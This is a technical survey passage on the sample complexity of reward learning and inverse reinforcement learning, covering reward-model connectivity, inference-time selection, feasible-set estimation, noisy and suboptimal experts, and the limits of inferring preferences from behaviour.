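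Their experiments show that connectivity isn't enough on its own. They trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested all four on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The margin is the typical gap between the learned rewards.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
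| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety and contain few comparisons like those in the test, which fits their low connectivity. SHP had the highest connectivity but smaller margins, and came second. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four datasets and one of them matched the test. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

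Some gaps in the network of comparisons are harmless. Annotators in RLHF normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be an advantage, because anything that shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount cancels out of the differences. But differences can be noisier than the scores themselves, so comparing answers is not always better than scoring them individually, or vice versa. A chatbot that only has to choose among answers to a given prompt doesn't need to know how prompts compare, but an agent whose actions determine which situation it faces next does.

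### Choosing a good answer without identifying the reward

A learner that only has to select good answers may need to know far less than the full reward function. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that picks one of k answers a language model generates for each prompt, without changing the model. Each answer is good or bad, and each generated answer is good with at least a fixed probability γ. During training, the learner sees which answers to a sample of prompts are good.

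Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can reach any desired accuracy from a finite number of training prompts if and only if the reward class has a finite alignment dimension. This dimension is defined using pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. It is the largest number of pairs for which, whichever answer is named the winner in each pair, some candidate reward makes all the winners good and all the other answers bad.

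The proof of sufficiency uses comparisons. The learner trains a rule that predicts which of two answers is good when exactly one of them is, then holds a tournament among the k answers and picks the one with the most wins. If there are B bad answers and the rule is right about every pair with one good and one bad answer, each good answer beats all B bad ones, while a bad answer can beat at most the other B − 1, so a good answer wins. To reach an error rate of ε, the learner uses on the order of (k²/ε) · (alignment dimension + log(1/δ)) training prompts, up to logarithmic factors. If γ is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, 19 answers per prompt are enough.

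The alignment dimension can be much smaller than the number of questions needed to identify the reward. If each of ten squares can be good or bad, identifying the reward takes ten yes/no questions, but the alignment dimension is five because ten squares form at most five non-overlapping pairs. If exactly one of 1,024 squares is good, the dimension is one because two non-overlapping pairs can't both contain the good square. The task is also easier here because the model already proposes the good square with probability γ.

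In an example by Hanneke and colleagues, the dimension is zero even though the learner never identifies the reward. There are infinitely many prompts, each with two possible answers. The first answer is always good, while the second may be good or bad, independently for each prompt. A learner that picks the first answer whenever it is available, and otherwise the second, needs no training data. But a learner that fits a reward to the data and maximises it can fail on every new prompt where both answers are available, because a reward that wrongly labels the second answer as good may fit the data equally well.

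A finite alignment dimension guarantees good choices only for prompts like those in training, and only from a model that already produces good answers often enough, so the learner may not know what the person wants. The theorem also assumes that the good-or-bad labels are correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover flaws that every annotator misses. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which reward classes are learnable when rewards can take any value between 0 and 1 and the learner sees only which of two answers the person prefers.

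## When the dynamics and the expert's policy must be estimated from samples

Most of the counts so far assume that the learner knows where every action leads. Without that knowledge, an expert's choices are hard to interpret. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may prefer carrots, or the treasure may be very hard to reach.

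Suppose the carrot path always succeeds, the treasure path succeeds with probability q, and failure is worth nothing. The person's recommendation of the carrot path then implies that the treasure is worth at most 1/q carrots. If the learner tries the treasure path 100 times and succeeds ten times, q probably lies between 0.04 and 0.16, so the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 25 carrots. The learner can narrow that range by trying the treasure path more times, but not by asking the person again.

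The learner has to collect both expert actions and transitions, which show where an action led. Only the expert actions take up the expert's time. With a generative model, such as a simulator that can start anywhere, the learner can try any action in any state. Without one, it has to begin each episode at the starting state and reach the states it wants to study from there.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

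Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples it takes to recover the feasible set, here all the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. In their setting a run lasts H steps without discounting, and rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. A reward function belongs to the set exactly when it has the form

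r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a),

where h is the step, p_h gives the transition probabilities, and V can be any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step. A_h(s, a) is a penalty, which is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. The first two terms are potential shaping. Since they contain the transition probabilities, a learner with the wrong dynamics gets the wrong set.

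Metelli and colleagues measure the error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a reward function in either set and the closest one in the other set. A small distance means that the estimated set contains a reward function close to every compatible one and includes none that are far from compatible. They prove that small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in the set. For instance, if the estimated probabilities for each action are off by a total of at most 0.001 and a run has 20 steps, the distance is at most about 0.04.

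Here the learner needs to know only which actions the expert ever takes, not their exact probabilities. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, one observation reveals it, so 100 states and 20 steps require 2,000 observations. An expert with several equally good options takes longer to observe. If the expert takes an action only 1% of the time in a given state and step, the learner needs about 460 observations of that state and step for a 99% chance of seeing it.

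Restricting the reward class can make the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior harder to estimate. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert chooses an action that leads to room L with probability 0.501 and to room R otherwise. The alternative leads to each room half the time. The expert's choice implies that L is at least as good as R. But a learner that estimates the probability at 0.499 concludes the opposite. Any error that moves the estimate below 0.5, however small, makes the distance between the true and estimated sets at least 1. If rewards could also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the chosen action would explain the choice, and the distance would be small.

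Metelli and colleagues find the same problem with rewards required to stay the same at every step, and with rewards required to make the expert's action better by a fixed margin. They add that this is a limitation of estimating the set through the dynamics, and doesn't show that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general.

### A lower bound and the source of each factor

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets within ε of the feasible set with probability 1 − δ needs, on some problem, an average of at least the order of

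(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples from a generative model. The theorem applies when ε is at most 1/64, δ is at most 1/32, and there are at least nine states, two actions and 12 steps. It holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so this is the cost of learning the dynamics.

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| S · A · H | Each state, action and step can have its own transition probabilities |
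| H²/ε² | An error in a probability can affect up to H steps of reward, so the probability must be accurate to about ε/H, which takes about (H/ε)² samples |
| log(1/δ) | The learner must be unlikely to confuse two nearly identical problems |
| S in the brackets | Each action can lead to any of S states, and all those probabilities matter for some compatible reward |

The proof combines two kinds of hard problem. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The expert takes a different action, so the learner must find the exception to know which rewards would justify the expert's choice, and this gives the log(1/δ) term. In the second, the expert's action is equally likely to lead to each of many states, while every other action makes some of those states slightly more likely and the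 rest slightly less likely. The learner has to tell the possible patterns apart, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states, which gives the S term.

If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and H³ becomes H². For five actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the formula gives these values.

| States | Dynamics that change with each step | Fixed dynamics |
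|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than the values themselves. Multiplying the number of states by 10,000 multiplies the count by almost 100 million, because the count grows as S² once S is much larger than log(1/δ).

Metelli and colleagues also show that a simple method matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every action in every state at every step equally often until its estimates are accurate enough. For 100 states with changing dynamics, their guarantee requires about 10¹⁵ samples.

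An ordinary grid is much easier than this worst case because each move leads to only a few neighbouring squares. A learner that knew this would have only a few probabilities to estimate per action. The accuracy target is also strict. By the argument for the earlier 2ε bound, a reward error of 0.01 can lower the total reward over a whole run by at most 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4, and that total can be as high as 20.

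### Exploring without a generative model

A robot can't jump to an arbitrary state to try an action there. Lindner and colleagues designed the AceIRL algorithm for a learner that must reach states by taking actions. In every state it visits, the learner sees an action recommended by the expert and then the result of its own action. It explores by picking a policy to follow for the next batch of episodes.

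After n visits to a state–action pair at step h, the algorithm assigns the reward there an uncertainty of

C = (H − h) · min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)),

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ℓ is a logarithmic term. The uncertainty is large for pairs it has rarely tried, and larger early in a run because more steps remain. The algorithm then adds up these uncertainties along possible paths, which gives an upper limit on how wrong its estimate of each action's value could be. It stops when four times the limit at the starting state is no more than ε.

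The simple version, AceIRL Greedy, explores as if C were the reward, so it heads for the states where its estimates are least certain. It needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the worst-case guarantee that Lindner and colleagues give for uniform sampling with a generative model, even though AceIRL Greedy has to reach states by acting in the environment.

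This bound has no extra factor of S, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound, because its ε measures error in value instead of reward. Metelli and colleagues also point out that its analysis compares the two sets using one reference reward from each, which is easier than matching the sets everywhere.

The full version of AceIRL makes two changes. It predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty, instead of going where the uncertainty is largest now. It also ignores policies that are clearly worse than the best one under its current estimate. Finding the exploration policy is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The guarantee becomes the smaller of H⁵SA/ε² and

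H⁴SA · (ε′/ε)² / gap²,

where ε′ is the remaining error before the last batch and the gap is the smallest advantage of the best action over another. If the gap is large and the batches are short, the full version can need far fewer samples than the worst case.

Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to find a policy that lost less than 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

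| Problem | Uniform sampling from any state | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Single chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random problems | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

Full AceIRL needed roughly half as many samples as random exploration on the double chain and about 40% fewer on the four paths. In both problems, a learner that moves at random seldom reaches the far end. Full AceIRL made little difference on the grid and the random problems. If a generative model is available, uniform sampling is the better choice for problems with long paths, since it needed less than a fifth as many samples on the double chain and the four paths.

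Those two results used batches of 50 episodes. With batches of 200, full AceIRL needed 16,160 samples on the four paths, only slightly fewer than random exploration, because it revised its plan too rarely. Smaller batches require fewer samples but more computation.

### Why the whole set is out of reach in large problems

With a million states, even a number of samples proportional to S is a lot to ask of an expert. A common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which d known features describe each state and action, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that even under this assumption, any algorithm that accurately estimates the feasible set needs a number of expert samples at least proportional to S. This holds even if the algorithm can ask about any state and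 the expert always gives the same answer for that state.

For example, suppose a person chooses between a quiet hotel and a busy one in each of a million towns. The reward depends on one feature and is w for a quiet hotel and −w for a busy one. If the person chooses the quiet hotel in every town, any w from 0 to 1 is compatible. If they choose the busy hotel in just one town, only w = 0 is compatible, because the quiet choices require w ≥ 0 and the busy one requires w ≤ 0. The learner can't tell which set is right until it has checked nearly every town.

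The obstacle is estimating the expert's policy, not the dynamics. If the learner knows the policy, Lazzati and colleagues show that on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. The feasible set also usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so no program can list them all.

### Checking one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask a different question. Given some reward function r, how badly would the expert be doing if r were the true reward? They measure this by the incompatibility of r,

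(best possible value under r) − (value of the expert's policy under r).

Every reward in the feasible set has an incompatibility of 0. In the hotel example, if each town is equally likely to come up and a person chooses the busy hotel in one town out of a million, w = 1 has an incompatibility of 0.000002. One exception no longer changes the answer much, so the learner doesn't have to find it.

In their own example, the expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup.

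| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly better | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best, others bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards, although the second is nearly right. The last row shows the limit of the new measure. That reward is very wrong about soup and cake, and a learner that acted on it would serve soup, but its incompatibility is low because the expert's choice only shows that no option is better than the muffin.

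The CATY-IRL algorithm works in two phases. It first explores the environment without using the demonstrations or any particular reward. Then, for each reward function it receives, it plans in its estimated environment to find the best possible value and subtracts the expert's value, which it estimates from the demonstrations. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. With a threshold of ε, it very probably accepts every reward in the feasible set, and any other reward it accepts has an incompatibility of at most 2ε.

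The number of states does not affect the sample bounds because the expert's value under a linear reward depends only on the expert's average feature totals, so the demonstrations only have to estimate those averages well. In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL needs at most on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, 20 steps, ε = 0.5 and 99% confidence, these formulas give about 1.5 million demonstrations and 1.9 billion episodes, regardless of the number of states.

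That is still far more than a person could demonstrate, although both figures are upper bounds that leave out constants. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that real environments may not be linear in any known set of features, and they didn't test the algorithm in experiments.

Without linear dynamics, the number of episodes needed for exploration depends on the number of states again. If the learner may have to check any reward function, it needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. They find the same rate for a learner that explores first and receives a reward to maximise later. If the learner only has to check a few known reward functions, the S in the brackets disappears. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with other accuracy measures,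 including for learners that have only a fixed dataset, and calls IRL "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the incompatibility measure to fixed datasets, but only for problems without linear structure.

### Fast rates in one known environment

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how many demonstrations a learner needs when it knows the dynamics. The learner sees n complete runs in a single environment. The reward is linear in d weights, and the learner models the expert with the exp(Q/λ) formula. It looks for weights whose predicted feature totals match the observed averages.

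Those averages are typically off by about 1/√n, and so are the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights, multiplied by the curvature, falls as d⋆/n. The effective dimension d⋆ equals λd if the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct. The divergence between the learned policy's runs and the expert's, minus the divergence that would remain with the best weights in the class, falls at the same rate.

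In the earlier example of a choice between two options whose rewards differ by x, the errors after 1,000 observed choices are:

| True difference x | Curvature | Typical error in x | Curvature × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

Every entry in the last column is 1/n, but the error in x is four times as large in the bottom row as in the top row. The theorem therefore guarantees a good prediction of the expert's behaviour in this environment, but it guarantees a good estimate of the reward only where behaviour is sensitive to the reward.

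A lower bound shows that the rate can't be improved when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. Even if the learner knows the weights to within a very small region, that region contains a reward for which any method has an error of at least cλd/n with probability one half, once n is large enough. The constant c is about 1/6,900 in the proof, so the bounds give different numbers of runs despite having the same rate.

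The upper bound holds only if the learner has a minimum number of runs, which rises as the smallest curvature shrinks. If some weights don't affect behaviour in the environment, the theorem covers only the identifiable subspace. Villin and colleagues enlarge this subspace by using several environments.

Random dynamics make the problem harder. Suppose a driver chooses a road that is usually fast but happens to be jammed on most of the observed days. A learner that matches average travel times may conclude that the driver doesn't mind delays. This extra noise can make d⋆ much larger than λd. Fitting the probabilities of the driver's choices would avoid this mistake, since a jam isn't a choice, but in general it requires non-convex optimisation, which can get stuck on a poor solution. It is an open question whether any method uses both data and computing time efficiently here.

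The fast rate also doesn't apply to every measure of success. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the reward lost when there is no entropy bonus falls only as 1/√n.

### Bayesian queries to a noisy expert

Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose the state where the expert demonstrates. The expert makes mistakes, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if all later actions are optimal. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The learner knows β and the dynamics, and starts with a prior over reward functions.

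The goal is a policy for the same environment that loses at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state, the learner tracks whether its preferred action is right, worse than some alternative by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because losing that amount at every step adds up to ε over a discounted run. The learner then requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain about these labels, a rule that Bajgar and colleagues call PAC-EIG.

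As long as no policy meets the goal, there is some state where the learner's preferred action has a probability of at least δ/S of being too costly. Observing the expert there provides at least a certain amount of information on average. The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so dividing it by that minimum gives a limit on the expected number of queries:

4 ln 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²].

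Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy expert. The bound is very loose. For 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion queries. In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid with β = 4 and only two possible starting squares, a variant of the method met the goal for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries, each for a single action. The variant gave more weight to the states its policy visited often. The theorem covers the unweighted method, which did about as well as its competitors.

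Another grid contains a jail that the expert can't leave, so every action there is equally good and the expert acts at random. An earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, selected the jail every time and learned nothing useful. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

The learner calculates the probability in this guarantee from its prior and its model of the expert. If the prior gives very little probability to the person's true reward, the learner can calculate a 90% probability that a policy is good enough even though the person would reject it.

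### Why the rates are not directly comparable

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate is for a squared error. To bring the error itself down to ε, the squared error must fall to ε², which takes on the order of d⋆/ε² runs. Much of the rate's apparent advantage over a 1/ε² bound therefore comes from notation. The results differ more in what the learner knows and how hard each sample is to obtain.

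| Result | What the learner knows at the start | What the bound counts | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | The expert's policy | Transitions from any chosen state | Every reward in the feasible set |
| Lindner and colleagues | Neither the policy nor the dynamics | Samples collected by exploring | The values of actions |
| Lazzati and colleagues | The features, in a linear MDP | Demonstrations and exploration episodes, separately | The incompatibility of each reward |
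| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The dynamics and features | Complete expert runs | The weights, scaled by curvature |
| Bajgar and colleagues | The dynamics, a prior and β | Single expert actions | The learner's policy in the same environment |

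## When the expert is not optimal

Most of the guarantees so far require an expert who always chooses the best option, or one whose randomness follows a known formula. Real people sometimes press the wrong key, but this is a random slip, and asking again corrects it. They also settle for a route that is good enough, and they will probably do so again, so the learner has to allow for choices that fall short of the best by a limited amount. People also misjudge odds and delays. If the learner's model of how they choose leaves this out, the learner can draw false conclusions even from perfectly consistent behaviour.

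### Asking again after a slip

The bonus method's seven demonstrations contain 693 yes/no answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, at least one almost certainly is. Suppose the learner asks for each demonstration five times and takes the majority answer in each state. A majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.00001. All 693 majorities are then right with a probability of about 99%, but the learner needs 35 demonstrations instead of seven.

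*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives a general rule. If each answer is wrong with probability α, a majority of R answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2R(½ − α)²). Adding this up over n questions shows that all the majorities are right with probability 1 − δ if

R ≥ ln(n/δ) / (2(½ − α)²).

For 693 questions and 95% confidence, this gives 30 repetitions per question when 10% of answers are wrong and 477 when 40% are. The rule is conservative, since a direct calculation shows that 15 repetitions are enough at 10%. The number of repetitions grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but it rises steeply as the error rate α approaches one half.

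Nowak avoids the extra factor of ln(n/δ) by not repeating questions. The learner reweights the candidates after each answer, as in Melo and Lopes's method, so a wrong answer lowers the true candidate's weight without eliminating it. If only one candidate gives different answers to neighbouring questions, the number of questions is proportional to log(N/δ) for N candidates. The learner must assume a higher error rate than the true one, or a wrong answer may change the weights too much.

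Wrong answers make some extra questions unavoidable. Finding one position among a million takes 20 questions if every answer is right. When 10% of answers are wrong, reaching 95% confidence takes an average of roughly 39 questions or more, according to a lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). Asking each of the 20 questions nine times and taking the majority answer would require 180 answers.

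Repetition doesn't help, however, if the person makes the same mistake every time.

### Shortfalls that add up

If a learner rules out every reward function under which a demonstration is suboptimal, a single slightly suboptimal demonstration will make it rule out the true one. Several of the earlier methods have robust versions in which the resulting error grows only in proportion to how suboptimal the demonstration is.

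Cai and colleagues illustrate their setting with a medical resident who recommends treatments and then sees what an experienced physician chooses. Each of the physician's choices must be at least as good as the resident's, by the physician's own criterion, but it doesn't have to be the best treatment. The learner's regret is then measured against what the physician did.

When the physician's choice is worse than the recommendation, it can push the learner's estimate away from the true weights. In the proof, with step size α, the squared distance grows by at most 3α times the shortfall, apart from the usual term added by each step. A correct choice reduces the squared distance by at least α times the learner's loss. The physician's worse choices therefore add at most three times the total shortfall C to the regret, and with a suitable step size the total regret is of order d + C.

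The learner needs an upper bound on C in advance. Its steps shrink so quickly that its estimate can move only a limited distance in total, which is why its regret stays finite. If bad demonstrations push the estimate too far away, later demonstrations can't bring it back, even if they are perfect.

Dewasurendra's robust voting method doesn't need such a bound. A small error by the expert can count against the true reward only in the most precise tests, which contribute little to the bound on total loss. The learner's loss is at most slightly more than the expert's total shortfall, plus a term that depends on the reward class. In the MovieLens experiment, the demonstrated choices had an average loss of 14.8, about four times the learner's.

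The effect of an imperfect expert also depends on how regret and the expert's errors are measured. When Sakaue and colleagues compare the learner with the expert's actual choices, the extra regret grows only with the square root of the expert's total shortfall. Comparing the learner with the best available choices adds the expert's full shortfall to the regret. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) instead counts the rounds in which the expert falls short, so a small error counts as much as a large one.

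### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

A learner that only has to keep up with a poor expert may remain poor itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kihyun Kim and colleagues, sets a more ambitious goal, which is to recover rewards that make the best behaviour optimal when no demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit εₖ on its shortfall. A reward R stays in the feasible set only if, for every k,

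(best possible value under R) − (value of demonstrator k's policy under R) ≤ εₖ.

Each condition can be written as linear inequalities, so standard software can search the set. The method fixes the overall scale of the rewards because a reward close to zero everywhere would otherwise satisfy every limit.

For example, three couriers run the same three errands, and each errand offers two options, A and B. The learner knows that one option in each errand is worth something and the other nothing, and that the three good options are worth 3 in total. It also knows that each courier's choices fall short of that total by at most 1.

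| Courier | Errand 1 | Errand 2 | Errand 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | A |
| Second | A | B | A |
| Third | A | A | B |

One courier misses an errand's value if A is the good option, and two miss it if B is. Together the couriers therefore miss 3, plus the value of any errand where B is good. They can't miss more than 3 in total, so A must be good in every errand. Each courier then misses the value of one errand. These values add up to 3 and none can exceed 1, so each is exactly 1. The learner has identified the reward even though each courier missed a third of the total value.

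This depends on tight limits. If the limit were 1.2 per courier, the learner would still know that A is always the good option, but an errand could be worth anything from 0.6 to 1.2. If the limit were above 1.5, B could be the good option in one of the errands.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. They also give two conditions under which truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal for every reward left in the set. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has a small declared limit. The second is that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. Under this condition, as with the couriers, no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal.

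The method was tested on a 400-square grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.39 with one demonstrator and by 0.04 with 20. A maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, barely improved, from 0.56 to 0.55.

In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators used one arithmetic tool correctly and made wrong calls to the other four. The scores learned from all five demonstrators ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance, because it rewards common behaviour and most demonstrators misused each tool.

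The method also selects a reward under which the demonstrators do much better than a poor baseline policy, so these results don't test the feasible set alone.

### Wishes and mistakes that cannot be told apart

If we limit how far people's behaviour can fall short of optimal, we assume that they more or less pursue their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

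Any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. For instance, if someone walks to square 3 and stays there, at least four explanations fit that behavior.

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To be on square 3 | Chooses the best policy |
| To avoid square 3 | Chooses the worst policy |
| Nothing in particular | Walks to square 3 out of habit |
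| To make exactly these moves | Takes the most rewarding move at each step |

An assistant that helps the first person reach square 3 would harm the second. If every reward remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward. The last two explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because specifying them takes little more than a description of the policy. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back.

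A realistic explanation is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are longer, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

### Whether more environments help

If the expert is optimal, changing the environment eventually reveals any difference in reward that matters, but this is no longer true if the expert's planner is unknown. Suppose someone would really get 0.6 from square 2 but always acts as if it were worth 0.3, because of a fear they wish they didn't have. In every environment, they behave exactly like an optimal person who values the square at 0.3, so each new environment makes the learner more certain of the wrong value.

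A constant bias can also look like different rewards in different environments. Suppose a person values square 2 at 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.8, while the learner assumes 0.9. In the twelve mazes where the route to square 3 takes k extra steps, the person walks there when 0.8^k is above 0.6, which is true for one or two extra steps but not three. The learner concludes that the value of square 2 lies between 0.9³ and 0.9² (0.729 and 0.81), and the person's choices in all twelve mazes fit that conclusion.

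The gamble method doesn't depend on the discount factor, so six gambles would put the value of square 2 between 0.594 and 0.609. The two ranges don't overlap, so something in the model is wrong, but this doesn't identify the error. The person could be more impatient than the learner assumed, or they could value square 2 at 0.77, have a discount factor of 0.9, and treat a 60% chance as if it were 77%.

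Further environments could separate these two explanations, because each explanation allows only one specific bias. If the planner can be anything, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. For any reward, some planner would do exactly what the person did in every environment.

### How small errors in the model affect the reward

In the maze example, an error of 0.1 in the discount factor shifted the estimated value by about 0.17. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that much smaller errors can have much larger effects. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. No matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, for some rewards the learner can be off by about 0.5 on this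 scale.

Potential shaping explains why. Suppose one square has a potential of 1,000. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't distinguish the original reward from one shaped with that factor. But if the true factor is 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels out and acts like a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends on the square, ten times the reward of the best square.

The same problem occurs with errors in the dynamics if the reward depends on where a move leads. Rewards of 1,000 for one outcome and −1,000 for another average to zero if both outcomes are equally likely. If the first outcome has a probability of 50.5%, the average is 10.

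Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the apparent preference. If someone chooses A over B 50.5% of the time, an error of one percentage point can make them appear to prefer B. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the size of rewards, although acting on the wrong preference might reduce the person's reward very little.

These are worst cases. If rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1, the learner can't choose a reward with shaping terms in the hundreds. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward class in this way, but warn that the restricted class must still contain the true reward.

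They also note that if the expert follows the exp(Q/λ) formula and the learner has the wrong λ, a common error, the estimated reward has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly. The scale matters, however, when the learner adds a known bonus to its estimate.

### Testing the model on new choices

One reply is that assumptions about human choice can be tested. The learner can use some environments to fit a reward and a model of how the person chooses, then predict the person's choices in other environments. If the predictions fail, researchers can improve the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work that adds known biases to the model by hand and work that learns the model from data.

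Such a test would catch the error about the impatient person. After the mazes, the learner would predict that the person prefers square 2 to a 70% chance of the best square, but the person would take the gamble. Moving the walls could also rule out habit, if the person then finds a new route.

The test would not detect the fear of square 2, because an optimal person who values the square at 0.3 makes the same choices everywhere. It also could not distinguish someone who pursues what they like from someone who reliably pursues what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so there is nothing left to predict, and the reward is still ambiguous.

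Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake. Few would object to assuming that people usually try to get what they want, and that is enough to dismiss the reversed explanation, in which they act against what they want. It is harder to decide whether someone who works late every night loves the job or can't say no. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

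### Signs that something is wrong

A learner that chooses its questions efficiently may not detect the expert's errors. In a binary search, both answers to each question are compatible with some of the remaining values, so the feasible set never becomes empty, even if half the answers are wrong. To detect errors, the learner has to ask some questions whose answers it already predicts.

Nowak gives a method for when the true candidate may not be on the list. The learner uses a third of its questions for the search and a third on random questions, and picks the best candidate from each. It uses the last third on questions where the two disagree, and keeps the one with fewer errors. With 300 questions, the expected error rate is at most 0.1 above that of the better of the two.

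| Fault | What a practitioner would notice | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The same question gets different answers, especially when the options are close in value | Majority votes or weights |
| Limited shortfall | Answers are consistent, and the feasible set is empty unless the learner allows a small shortfall | Looser limits, and demonstrators with different weaknesses |
| Wrong model whose effect varies | Some reward fits each type of environment but none fits all, and predictions fail mainly in one type, such as those with long delays | A model that includes the suspected bias, tested on new choices |
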